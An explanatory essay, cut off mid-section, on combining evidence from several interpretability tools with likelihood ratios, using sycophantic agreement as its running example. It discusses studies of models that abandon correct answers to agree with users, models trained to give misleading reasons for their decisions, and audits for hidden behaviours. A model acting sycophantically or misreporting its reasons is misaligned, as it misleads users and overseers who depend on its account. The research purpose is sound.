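# Combining uncertain evidence from several interpretability tools about one model

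## What the tools report and which claim they bear on

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network between its input and its output. Researchers have developed several families of tools for studying large language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Each tool gives a partial view and is sometimes wrong, so someone investigating a model usually has to combine findings from several tools into one judgement. The methods for combining them come mostly from statistics and from older work on expert systems (programs that reasoned from hand-written rules). Different methods can produce quite different degrees of confidence from the same findings.

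### Activations and the tools that read them

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe each layer as a pair of additions. First a set of attention heads gathers information from earlier token positions and adds it to the current vector, then a feedforward block transforms the result at each position separately and adds its own output:

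h(layer) = h(previous layer) + attention output + feedforward output

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. The activations are all the intermediate numbers in this computation. The vector after the last layer equals the initial vector plus every component's update, so it makes sense to ask how much one component contributed.

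Most of the examples below concern sycophantic agreement, a model's tendency to abandon a correct answer when the user states a wrong one. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, studied it in three open models with seven to nine billion parameters. They asked each multiple-choice science question twice, once plainly and once with an added line in which the user endorses a wrong option.

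A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. They train it on labelled activation vectors from one place in the network, and it learns a rule for predicting the label, which they test on examples held back from training. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, fitted probes to whole layers and to single heads, labelling sycophantic examples 1 and the others 0. They used logistic regression, which predicts σ(w·h + b), where h is the activation vector and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The learned weights w define a direction in activation space. High accuracy can mislead, since a flexible enough classifier will fit almost anything. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, therefore recommend also training the same probe on random labels and subtracting its accuracy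 from the accuracy on the real labels.

Attribution methods take one prompt and one output, usually the logit of the token the model produced, and give each input token a score. Many use the gradient, the rate at which the logit changes as a token's vector changes slightly. The size of the gradient measures sensitivity, and multiplying the gradient by the vector gives a rough estimate of importance. But a gradient only describes how the model responds to inputs very close to the one tested, and it can fall to nearly zero. Integrated gradients addresses this by averaging gradients along a straight path from a neutral baseline to the prompt. Other methods delete a token and record how far the output probability falls. For sycophancy, the contrastive method that Ferrando and colleagues describe seems the best fit. It scores each token by its effect on the difference between two logits, which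 here would be those of the user's answer and the correct one.

Circuit analysis produces a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that supposedly carries out a given task. The investigator specifies the task with one or more prompts and supplies a measure of performance. One automatic method, ACDC, works backwards from the output. It replaces what each connection transmits with values from a corrupted prompt, and prunes the connection if the output changes by less than a set threshold. This requires a separate run for every connection. Edge attribution patching is much faster because it estimates all the effects together, multiplying the gradient at each connection by the difference between its clean and corrupted activations. Circuit Tracer, a newer method, replaces the feedforward blocks with a more readable approximation and then draws a graph for one prompt. Barez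 and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains only 60 to 80% of the variance in behaviour.

Activation patching is an experiment on the running model in which the investigator runs two prompts, copies an activation from one run into the other and measures how the output changes. Chen and colleagues copied the final token's residual stream, one layer at a time, from the plain run into the run with the wrong opinion. They scored each patch from 0 (no movement back towards the plain run's answer) to 1 (full recovery). In Llama-3.1-8B the score began to rise around layer 12, although the model only retrieved an answer from layer 17 on. When they instead swapped the letters on two options and stated no opinion, as a control, the score stayed near zero until layer 17, so the early rise looks specific to the opinion. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) patched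 in both directions. Activations from the plain run brought sycophancy in their Llama model down 36%, and the reverse swap raised the rate to 47%.

A sparse autoencoder takes one activation vector h and rewrites it as a much longer list of numbers z, nearly all of them zero. An encoder produces the list and a decoder D tries to rebuild the original vector from it. Training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

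where the first term penalises bad reconstruction and the second, with a weight λ, penalises large or numerous entries. Each entry is a feature, and for any input the tool reports which features are active and how strongly. Features arrive without names. A person or another model reads the passages that activate a feature most and proposes a description, perhaps "the user states a belief". Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on causal reasoning in interpretability, object that many different sparse lists can score about equally well on this objective. A neat feature is thus weak evidence that the model itself computes in those terms.

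### Stating one claim

Suppose an investigator has a probe that decodes the user's opinion from a middle layer, an attribution score that is high on the opinion's tokens, and a traced path from those tokens to the answer. Because these findings are about three different things, multiplying or averaging them is meaningless until there is one proposition that each makes more or less likely. Joshi and colleagues use the statistical term "estimand" for the quantity that would answer a question if one could compute it exactly, and they observe that interpretability studies often leave their estimand implicit.

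The scope of the claim also matters. Chen and colleagues found attention heads that carried a stated opinion, then switched to free-form questions, to a two-round conversation, and to an opinion that described the answer without naming it. In each case, eight of the ten most influential early heads matched those from the original format. When the user asked "Are you sure?" without proposing anything, the overlap dropped to four in ten, and the correlation between the heads' effects in the two settings was 0.27. Evidence about how a model handles vague pushback is therefore poor evidence about how it handles a stated opinion, even though both are called sycophancy.

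A more common mistake is to confuse the claim that a model encodes some property X with the claim that it uses X. A model encodes X, in the weak sense, if a classifier can recover X from its activations, and it uses X if its output would change if X were missing or different. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey and colleagues (2025) note that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output, and conclude that researchers should use probing only to generate hypotheses.

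If the prompt states the user's opinion, for example, the model's activations will probably carry some trace of it, whether the model goes on to follow the user or contradict them.

One way to test whether a model uses information is to remove it and measure the effect on the model's predictions. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar and colleagues (2020) trained probes for linguistic properties, erased the directions those probes relied on, and measured how much the predictions worsened. They found that high probe accuracy did not mean the model used the property. Their erasure method was rather crude, however. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, a 2025 comparison of removal methods, found that in two out of three cases random erasures harmed the main task more than the original targeted ones, and that two newer methods isolated the information better.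 A null result is also ambiguous, because if a model stores a property in two places, erasing one copy may change nothing.

The literature has not settled what "encodes" means. Barez and colleagues accept "P is encoded" as a fair description of what a probe establishes. Joshi and colleagues count "encodes" among the strongest causal verbs and recommend "is decodable from" instead. Below, "encodes" has only the weaker meaning, that P is decodable.

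### The causal ladder

The difference between encoding and use fits a more general scheme by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who sorted causal questions into three levels. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) calls them seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing covers questions such as what we can infer about a disease from a symptom. Doing covers whether my headache will go away if I take an aspirin, and imagining covers whether it was the aspirin that stopped my headache.

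Joshi and colleagues apply this ladder to interpretability, using a model's refusal of harmful requests as their example. On the first rung, association, the experimenter tests whether some activation h predicts refusal y, that is, whether p(y | h) differs from p(y). A positive result supports only the claim that refusal is decodable from that layer. On the second rung, intervention, the experimenter sets the activation to a chosen value, written do(h := h̃) in Pearl's notation, and compares p(y | do(h := h̃)) with the baseline. If refusal becomes more or less frequent, then intervening at that spot changes refusal under the conditions tested. It doesn't follow that this is the mechanism of refusal, because other routes through the network might have the same effect. On the third rung, the counterfactual, the experimenter takes a single case in which a user's prompt got past the model's refusals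 and asks what change inside the network would have made it refuse that time.

Evidence from one rung does not establish a claim on the next. In this scheme, probes, attribution scores and sparse autoencoder readouts sit on the first rung, while patching and circuit work based on ablation (switching components off) reach the second. The placement of attribution is debatable, because one way to compute it is to delete a word from the prompt and rerun the model. That looks like an intervention on the input, and the same paper lists prompt perturbations on the second rung. The placement of circuits presumably depends on the method, since a graph computed only from gradients and never checked by ablation seems closer to the first rung.

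Answering a counterfactual question, the third rung, takes three steps: infer the hidden factors that shaped the observed run, make the change, and recompute with those factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues say that ordinary patching performs only the second step. Arguably, that is enough for a network that behaves identically every time it gets the same prompt and random seed, because rerunning it with one activation altered gives the counterfactual. Joshi and colleagues list as an open question when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide in language models.

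In a pilot study for the same paper, language models annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. Of the claims with valid scores, 53.5% had wording that could imply a higher rung than the method reached. For 12.4% the gap was two rungs, typically because the write-up used "encodes" for a probe result. These figures are uncertain because agreement among the annotating models was moderate, and the 53.5% falls to 47.0% if one treats phrases like "the circuit" as mere names. Even the lower figure is a problem for anyone who pools findings by collecting sentences from abstracts, since about half of those sentences may read as support for a stronger claim than the experiment tested.

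First-rung evidence can still shift the probability of a second-rung claim without coming close to proving it. The evidence only has to turn up more often when the claim is true than when it is false. The gap between the rungs means a high rate of false alarms.

### Odds, likelihood ratios and the running example

The following sections use one example, with one claim, three findings and a fixed set of invented numbers. The claim, H, is that a model's answer depends on the opinion the user stated, so the model would have answered differently if the prompt had contained a different opinion or none. The direct test of H is to delete the opinion and run the model again. The example leaves this test out so that the verdict rests only on the internal evidence.

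Before looking at any findings, the investigator gives H a prior probability of 0.2. Pooling is easier with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The prior odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, or one to four.

Each tool has a hit rate, the probability that it reports a finding when H is true, and a false-alarm rate, the probability that it reports one when H is false. The first divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. By Bayes' theorem,

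P(H | finding) = P(finding | H) × P(H) / P(finding)

and the same holds with "not H" in place of H. Dividing the one equation by the other cancels P(finding) and leaves a simple rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio above 1 raises them. The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds.

In the example, the probe recovers the user's opinion from the activations, the attribution method gives the opinion's tokens a high score, and circuit tracing draws a path from those tokens to the answer.

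| Tool | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Probability of H from this finding alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.27 |
| Attribution | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Circuit tracing | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.43 |

The probe has the highest hit rate of the three tools but is the weakest evidence, because it can usually recover the opinion even from a model that ignores it. Failing to recover the opinion would have been stronger evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, which would cut the odds to a quarter.

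Real rates are harder to obtain than the table suggests, and the next section covers those that have been measured. Estimating a false-alarm rate requires cases where the user stated an opinion and the model's answer did not depend on it. Chen and colleagues kept only the questions on which the opinion flipped the answer. That was sensible for studying the mechanism, but their probe results could therefore help estimate only a hit rate, not a false-alarm rate.

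The simplest way to combine the three findings is to multiply their ratios, which gives 1.5 × 4 × 3 = 18. Multiplying the prior odds of 0.25 by 18 gives posterior odds of 4.5. The probability of H is then 4.5/5.5, or about 0.82, whereas no single finding alone raises it above 0.50.

Counting cases gives the same result. In 1,000 cases like this one, H is true in 200. All three tools report a finding in 200 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 86.4 of those, assuming their hits are unrelated. In the 800 cases where H is false, all three give a false alarm in 800 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 19.2. H is therefore true in 86.4 of the 105.6 cases with three findings, or 82%.

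Both multiplications assume conditional independence, which means that once the truth about H is fixed, one tool's result carries no information about another's. Among cases where H is true, a hit by the probe must not make a hit by the attribution method more likely, and among cases where H is false, a false alarm by one must not make a false alarm by the other more likely. Across a mix of true and false cases, the results of good tools will still tend to agree, because they all respond to whether H is true.

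The answer of 0.82 is right if the three tools are independent both given H and given not-H, a condition the rest of the text examines. Independence given not-H looks like the more fragile assumption. It implies that when H is false, all three tools give false alarms together with probability 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.024, about one case in forty. But attribution and circuit tracing often compute their scores from the same gradients, so a single fault could well cause false alarms in both, and the real probability might be a good deal higher.

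## How strongly a single tool's finding supports the claim

### From a score to a likelihood ratio

No interpretability tool has a known hit rate. A probe has an accuracy, an attribution method gives each token a number, and circuit work usually produces a faithfulness score, which measures how well the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour. To turn any of these into a likelihood ratio, an investigator needs test models for which the claim is already known to be true or false. For the running example, researchers can train some test models whose answers depend on the user's stated opinion and some whose answers do not.

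The investigator picks a threshold, runs the tool the same way on every test model and counts how many models of each kind score above the threshold. Suppose 16 of the 20 models that follow the opinion get an attribution score above it, and so do 4 of the 20 that ignore it. The hit rate is then 0.8, the false-alarm rate is 0.2 and the likelihood ratio of a finding is 0.8/0.2 = 4, which are the figures for attribution in the example.

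A stricter threshold usually produces fewer false alarms but fewer hits, so a finding becomes stronger evidence for the claim and the lack of one becomes weaker evidence against it. The investigator should fix the threshold before counting, or choose it on a separate batch of models, because the threshold that looks best on one batch will probably do worse on the next. Any threshold also discards information, since a score just above it counts the same as a much higher one. Using the ratio p(s | H)/p(s | not H) for the exact score s would keep that information, but it requires estimating the whole distribution of scores in both groups, and 20 models per group are too few for that.

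### Why 95% accuracy is not 95% confidence

A probe's accuracy is the proportion of inputs on which it is correct. If a probe recovers the user's opinion on 95% of held-out prompts, that figure measures how readable the opinion is in one model's activations. How strongly it supports H depends on how often a probe would do equally well on models that ignore the opinion. With the rates in the running example, even this high accuracy raises the probability of H only from 0.2 to 0.27.

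Even for a single prompt, a probe's accuracy is not the probability that a flag is correct. Suppose a probe detects stated opinions with a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and one prompt in twenty contains an opinion. Among 1,000 prompts, the probe flags on average 47.5 of the 50 that contain an opinion and 47.5 of the 950 that do not. A flagged prompt therefore has a 50% chance of containing an opinion, although the probe is 95% accurate.

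*Case Study*, an assessment of probing on a website about the validity of interpretability claims, notes that without calibration against models of known capacity, an accuracy of 75% could mean either that the model represents a concept weakly or that the probe is underpowered. It also calls a probe's failure informative and its success ambiguous, which fits the running example's ratios of 0.25 for failure and 1.5 for success.

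In 2019, Hewitt and Liang introduced the random-label baseline that Barez and colleagues recommend, calling it a control task. Probes can reach respectable accuracy even on random labels, because activation vectors have so many dimensions that a classifier can often find some way to separate the examples. The difference between a probe's accuracy on the real labels and on random labels is therefore a better score to put a threshold on than raw accuracy. However, it corrects only for the probe's flexibility and doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds.

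### Networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the same idea to language models, with a randomly weighted network in place of the salmon. Such a network cannot contain the mechanism the researcher is looking for, so any explanation the tool finds there is a false alarm.

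Adebayo and colleagues ran an early check of this kind in 2018 on saliency maps, which are attribution scores drawn over an image. They randomised a network's weights and found that the maps could still look plausible. The 2025 paper turns this into a formal test. One applies the tool to the trained network and to B networks with the same architecture and random weights, then computes

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

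A small p means that random networks rarely do as well. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/101, or about 0.01, and with only 20, p can still fall below 0.05.

The paper reports three experiments with probes, each using 100 random networks for comparison. In the first, probes predicted whether a film review was positive from the layers of BERT, an older language model. Every layer of the trained model did much better than random guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. In the second, probes predicted parts of speech, and only the middle layers did significantly better than random networks. The third tested whether probes could predict a place's latitude and longitude from its name, using a small model called Pythia-160m. The researchers kept the trained word embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) and randomised everything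 after them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, and probes could still explain about 38% after the embeddings had passed through all the random layers. The trained model's last layers did clearly better than that.

If an investigator counted any accuracy well above guessing as a finding, random networks would probably produce one almost every time on these tasks. The false-alarm rate would be close to 1, and so would the likelihood ratio. Requiring p ≤ 0.05 limits the false-alarm rate among random networks to 5%, but it also lowers the hit rate. BERT has presumably learned something about sentiment, yet none of its layers passed. A failure to pass also does not mean that the information is missing. Much of the information about parts of speech is already in the token embeddings and survives random processing, so the test measures how much the trained layers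 add.

The 5% also applies only to random networks, the easiest false case to rule out. For H, the false cases that matter are trained models that represent the user's opinion but don't use it. A probe on such a model would outperform probes on any number of random networks and still be a false alarm. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists some less drastic comparisons, such as randomising one block of layers, shuffling the labels or using a partly trained copy of the model. Each gives a false-alarm rate against a different alternative, and an investigator should use the one closest to the way the claim could be false.

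Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. Heap and colleagues (2025), cited in the same paper, found apparently interpretable features in transformers with random weights. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment that used a trained language model but froze part of the autoencoder at random values. When five features were used to predict a property, these partly random autoencoders scored within 3 to 8% of fully trained ones. Another version, whose decoder could change only slightly from its random starting values, reconstructed activations as well as ordinary autoencoders did, and sometimes better. A good score on either measure is therefore weak evidence that the features are learned rather than random.

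### Pando: 720 models with known rules

Random networks provide cases where a claim is false. To measure how often a tool detects a true claim, researchers also need models that contain a known mechanism. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 versions of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. Each input describes a car, a film or a request to an AI system using ten fields, such as price, colour and horsepower for a car. Each rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of these fields. A very simple rule would be to answer yes if the car is used. The team trained 20 models for every combination of topic, number of fields in the rule and explanation condition, and kept only models that followed their rule at least 95% of the time.

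If a model will describe its rule when asked, a tool may seem to help when it only repeats what a question would have revealed. Zhong and colleagues think AuditBench, another collection of models with hidden behaviours, has this weakness. To avoid it, they trained their models under three explanation conditions. A third of the models gave the true reason after each decision, and a third gave no reason. The rest still made the correct decision but gave a false reason, taken from a second tree that shared no fields with the real one.

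For each model studied, an AI investigator (GPT-5.1) received ten random inputs with the model's decisions, plus the output of at most one tool on those inputs, and wrote down the rule it inferred. GPT-4.1 then applied that rule to 90 new inputs. The score is the percentage of predictions that matched the studied model's decisions.

Two of the tools were attribution methods, plain gradients and relevance patching, the second of which changes the backward pass that computes the gradients. The logit lens converts activations from intermediate layers into scores for words, as if they came from the last layer. The investigators could also get sparse autoencoder features ranked by gradient, or the graph from a circuit tracer. In another condition, without access to the model's internals, the researchers began the reply with "yes, because" or "no, because" and let the model finish the sentence.

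| Added to the ten decisions | No explanation | Faithful explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| The model's own stated reason | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |

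Each figure is an average over about 240 models, with a 90% interval of roughly two points either way. Asking the model beat every tool when it explained itself honestly, but was slightly worse than having no tool or explanation when it gave false reasons. Investigators who read the false reasons named the decoy fields more often than chance would predict (21.8% against 15.2%). Only the two attribution methods helped in all three conditions, and the other tools made little difference.

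Even the best gain is modest. Zhong and colleagues also tried a program that did not use the model's internals. It generated 200,000 random decision trees, discarded those that contradicted the ten known decisions, and took a majority vote among the rest. It scored 77.1% in the condition without explanations and 78.5% in the misleading condition, so knowing what sort of rule to expect helped about as much as gradient attribution.

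Accuracy understates what attribution contributed, because predicting a decision requires the exact cut-off values as well as the right fields. The researchers also scored how well the inferred rule named the right fields, using F1, which combines the share of named fields that were correct with the share of correct fields that were named. Without explanations, relevance patching reached an F1 of 78.4%, against 61.6% with no tool. For rules with four fields, the two scores were 56.7% and 34.0%, although every method's accuracy was around 60%. Attribution also helped more when data were scarce. With three known decisions instead of ten, and no honest explanation to read, relevance patching led by about ten points.

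Circuit tracing did no better than using no tool, which suggests that the likelihood ratio of 3 in the running example may be too high. The comparison is rough, because finding a whole rule from ten cases is harder than judging whether one known piece of text affects an answer. The result also depends on how well GPT-5.1 could use the circuit graphs, which were so long that the team had to filter them and cut them to about 200,000 tokens. A graph may contain a good signal that the model reading it fails to find.

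### What the scores were responding to

To assess the tools separately from the model reading their output, Zhong and colleagues analysed the scores directly. They took 80 of the car models and five fields with two possible values each, and asked how much of the variation in a tool's scores came from the field's identity, its value, and whether it was part of the hidden rule.

| Tool | Which field | Value of the field | Whether the rule uses it |
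|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Gradient attribution | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Autoencoder features, most distinctive | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Autoencoder features, ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The logit lens scores depended mostly on which field was being scored. Some field names scored high in every model, whether or not the model's decisions depended on those fields. These scores lead to false alarms for the same reason as a probe that recovers the user's opinion from a model that ignores it.

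A related analysis covered all ten fields and measured the AUC, the probability that a model whose rule uses a field gets a higher score for that field than a model whose rule does not. A useless score has an AUC of 0.5. The average AUC was 0.90 for relevance patching, 0.85 for gradients, and about 0.50 for the logit lens and every version of the autoencoder scores. If the scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.90 would allow a threshold with a hit rate of 0.82 and a false-alarm rate of 0.18, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 4.5. An AUC of 0.85 would give a ratio of about 3.3. The invented ratio of 4 for attribution is therefore realistic, at least for small models with planted rules.

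In these data, the average gradient score for price was 45.6 in models that ignored price and 211 in models that used it, while the average for colour was only 25.8 in models that used colour. With a single threshold for all fields, an investigator would routinely conclude that models used price when they didn't, and would miss their use of colour. Each score should therefore be compared with scores for the same kind of input. An investigator studying opinions, for example, should calibrate attribution on opinions.

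Zhong and colleagues also tested whether a better investigator could get more from the tools by combining them. They gave an AI coding agent about 25 hours and $600 of computing credit to improve an investigator that began with gradients and the model's stated reasons. The agent tried 78 versions. It replaced plain gradients with relevance patching, added a list of simple candidate rules that fitted the data, and rewrote the instructions so that the investigator checked its rule against every example. More than 45 other attempts brought no improvement, including some that used autoencoder features, attention weights and probes.

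The final version scored 82.7% on the car models and 80.6% on the other two topics, compared with 80.7% and 79.2% for relevance patching alone. Most of these differences are within the margin of error, though the improvement in naming the right fields was more reliable (85.0% compared with 80.1% on the cars). Part of the difficulty was noise, because early on the agent tested its ideas on four models at a time, and the same code could score 83.5% in one run and 77.3% in the next.

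### A limit on what a tool can add

The faithful condition shows that a tool's value depends on what the investigator already has. Zhong and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let D be the known decisions, V the model's stated explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's decision on it. Let Acc* be the accuracy of the best possible predictor that uses the evidence in brackets together with X. Then

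0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √( ½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X) )

The conditional mutual information I(Y; W | D, V, X) measures how much, on average, seeing W reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows D, V and X. It is measured in nats, and the outcome of a fair coin toss carries about 0.69 nats. If the tool only repeats information already in the explanation, the term is zero and the tool cannot improve the best prediction, even if it is perfectly accurate.

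The left-hand inequality holds because a predictor can always ignore W. For the right-hand one, let q be the probability of a yes before seeing W, and q′ the probability afterwards. The best guess is the more likely answer, which is correct with probability ½ + |q − ½|, so seeing W can raise the probability of being correct by at most |q′ − q|. Pinsker's inequality bounds this shift by √(KL/2), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. Averaging over all cases gives the right-hand inequality, because the average of a square root is never more than the square root of the average, and the average of KL is the conditional mutual information.

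A small amount of information can be enough for a noticeable gain in accuracy. To raise the best achievable accuracy by 4.7 points, the lead of relevance patching without explanations, W must carry at least 2 × 0.047² ≈ 0.0044 nats. But information does not always improve accuracy. In the running example, the probe is used to predict H itself. Before the probe, the best guess is that H is false, which is right 80% of the time. A finding raises the probability of H to 0.27 and a failure lowers it to 0.06, so the best guess is still that H is false and accuracy does not improve. Yet the probe carries about 0.038 nats of information, for which the bound would allow a gain of up to 14 points.

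Measuring only accuracy in Pando would miss some of the evidence a tool can provide. A tool that never changes the investigator's best guess can still deserve a likelihood ratio other than 1, and it might change that guess when combined with other findings. Pando's AUC figures are more informative here, but the logit lens and autoencoder scores do no better by that measure.

The theorem concerns an ideal predictor, which never does worse when given more information, but real investigators can. With faithful explanations, the score was 70.7% with circuit tracing and 73.0% with no tool. The difference may be due to chance, but it could also come from a long and distracting output. The same reasoning applies when W is one tool and the earlier evidence comes from another, as discussed in the section on shared errors.

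### How uncertain the ratio itself is

A likelihood ratio estimated from a few dozen models is rather uncertain. Four false alarms in 20 models give an estimated false-alarm rate of 0.2, but other rates could easily have produced the same count. The usual 95% interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.44. There is only a 2.5% chance of four or more false alarms at the lower rate, and of four or fewer at the upper rate. The following table shows how this range affects the example if the hit rate is exactly 0.8. As before, the last column multiplies in the ratios of the other two tools.

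| False-alarm rate of attribution | Likelihood ratio | Probability of H from attribution alone | Probability of H from all three tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | 1.8 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| 0.20 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 0.06 | 14 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

Uncertainty about one tool's false-alarm rate can move the pooled probability from two in three to more than nine in ten. The real range is wider, because the hit rate is also an estimate (16 out of 20 is compatible with anything from 0.56 to 0.94) and the other two tools' rates are uncertain too. Testing more models reduces the uncertainty slowly. With 40 false alarms in 200 models, the interval for the false-alarm rate narrows to between 0.15 and 0.26, and the ratio of hit rate to false-alarm rate lies between about 3 and 5.4.

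The false-alarm rate deserves most of the effort because it is the denominator of the ratio, and a good tool's rate is small and therefore hard to estimate. If the 20 models had produced no false alarms, the naive ratio would be infinite and a single finding would prove H. A simple correction is to treat all false-alarm rates as equally likely before the test, then update on the results. The chance of an alarm in the next case where H is false is then (false alarms + 1)/(models + 2). With no false alarms in 20 models, this gives 1/22 and a ratio of 17.6. With four, it gives 5/22 and a ratio of 3.5, a little below the original 4.

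This averaged ratio is the right number to use for a single finding, and the probability of H becomes 0.47. The interval is still worth reporting next to it so that readers can see how much the conclusion might change after another round of testing.

### Whether the rates carry over to ordinary models

These intervals assume that the 20 test models are a random sample of the kind of model under investigation, which is rarely true. Nearly all measured rates come from models with planted behaviours, whereas an ordinary model acquires its behaviours through much longer and more varied training.

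*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, each trained further on a narrow task. It compared each model's activations with those of the original model on text unrelated to the task. An automated investigator given these differences was far more successful at identifying the subject of the extra training than investigators that could only talk to the model. An ordinary model may well have no such traces, in which case hit rates measured on narrowly trained models are too high to apply to it.

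In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) measured how much the training method matters. They gave small models one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever the conversation turned to the military, using seven training methods adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then tried to discover the quirks with several tools, including activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time. The team also distilled these models, training a second set on the first set's outputs. The distilled models showed the quirks just as often, but the oracles' success rate fell to 16.3%. It was 5.6% for models distilled from those that had learned by comparing preferred and rejected answers.

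If the hit rate of attribution in the running example fell in the same proportion, it would go from 0.8 to about 0.32. With an unchanged false-alarm rate, the likelihood ratio of a finding would drop from 4 to 1.6. A low attribution score, which was fairly good evidence against H, would become very weak evidence, with its ratio rising from 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 to 0.68/0.8 = 0.85. An investigator would then be wrong to take a low score as reassurance.

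No simple adjustment corrects for this. Mixing unrelated text into the training data, the remedy the 2025 paper recommends, lowered the oracles' success in two of Szablewski and colleagues' eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. The ranking of training methods also changed from one quirk to another, but shuffling the training data changed very little. This suggests that 20 models made by one recipe provide far less information than 20 made by different recipes, and that an interval computed from models sharing a recipe is too narrow.

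Planted models can also make a tool look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 of the Pando models and found that the training had damaged them. The models scored 86% as well as the original Gemma on a test of general conversation, and 47% as well on a measure of how natural their written reasoning looked. After the researchers retrained all 80 with a gentler method, the logit lens became more useful mainly for the models whose general abilities recovered most, so the damage may explain some of its poor results in Pando. But Zhong and colleagues had mixed general text into their training and saw no significant benefit for any tool of this kind, so I don't expect that using less damaged models would fully fix the logit lens's poor results.

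Most of these studies measure only hits, but calculating a likelihood ratio also requires the false-alarm rate. False alarms are easy to count in Pando because every rule leaves at least six of the ten fields unused. Szablewski and colleagues estimated the rate by checking how often the oracles' answers about one quirk happened to match a different quirk. Such matches were very rare.

For some claims, an investigator can avoid planted models. They could run several hundred prompts on ordinary models, use the direct test of H (deleting the opinion) to sort the prompts into cases where H is true and cases where it is false, and count each tool's hits and false alarms. The resulting rates would be easy to obtain and would come from the kind of model the claim is about. A claim about a hidden goal has no such test. The best substitute is probably a set of planted models made by several different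 methods, with a separate likelihood ratio for each method. The spread between the ratios would show how much they depend on the way the models were made.

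## Certainty factors and why treating each rule separately failed

After estimating the strength of each finding, an investigator still needs a way to combine them. Multiplying likelihood ratios requires two rates for every tool and an assumption of conditional independence that may well be false. In the 1970s, the developers of MYCIN, a medical program, tried to avoid the same problem by attaching one number, a certainty factor, to each of the program's rules and combining the numbers with simple arithmetic. This approach is still tempting in interpretability because it is easy to write a rule such as "if attribution is high, the answer probably depends on the opinion" and give it a score.

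### Why MYCIN's authors avoided probability

MYCIN was a Stanford expert system that identified the likely bacterial cause of a patient's meningitis or blood infection and recommended antibiotics. It had about 500 rules of the form "if E then H", where E is a piece of evidence and H a hypothesis. For example, the way an organism stains and clumps under the microscope might be evidence that it is Staphylococcus. The doctors who supplied the rules were seldom certain of them. In *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984) recall that the doctors used words such as "suggests" and "lends credence to".

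The MYCIN team first planned to express this uncertainty as probabilities, but a full treatment needs a probability for every combination of findings. Ten yes-or-no findings can occur in 1,024 combinations, so each organism needs 1,023 separate probabilities, and MYCIN's list had 120 organisms. In *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, Adams (1976) says the main practical obstacle to using Bayes' theorem in medicine is the lack of adequate data.

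A shortcut, then known as "idiot Bayes" and now usually called naive Bayes, assumes that the patient has exactly one of the listed diseases and that the findings are conditionally independent given each disease. Heckerman explains in his encyclopedia article *The Certainty-Factor Model* that these assumptions made medical programs practical but were often inaccurate, and that Shortliffe and Buchanan devised certainty factors to avoid them. Some of the team also preferred to ask doctors for one number per rule instead of two or more.

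### The formulas

A certainty factor is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how much a piece of evidence changes belief in a hypothesis. A value of 1 means the evidence proves the hypothesis, −1 means it disproves the hypothesis, and 0 means it makes no difference.

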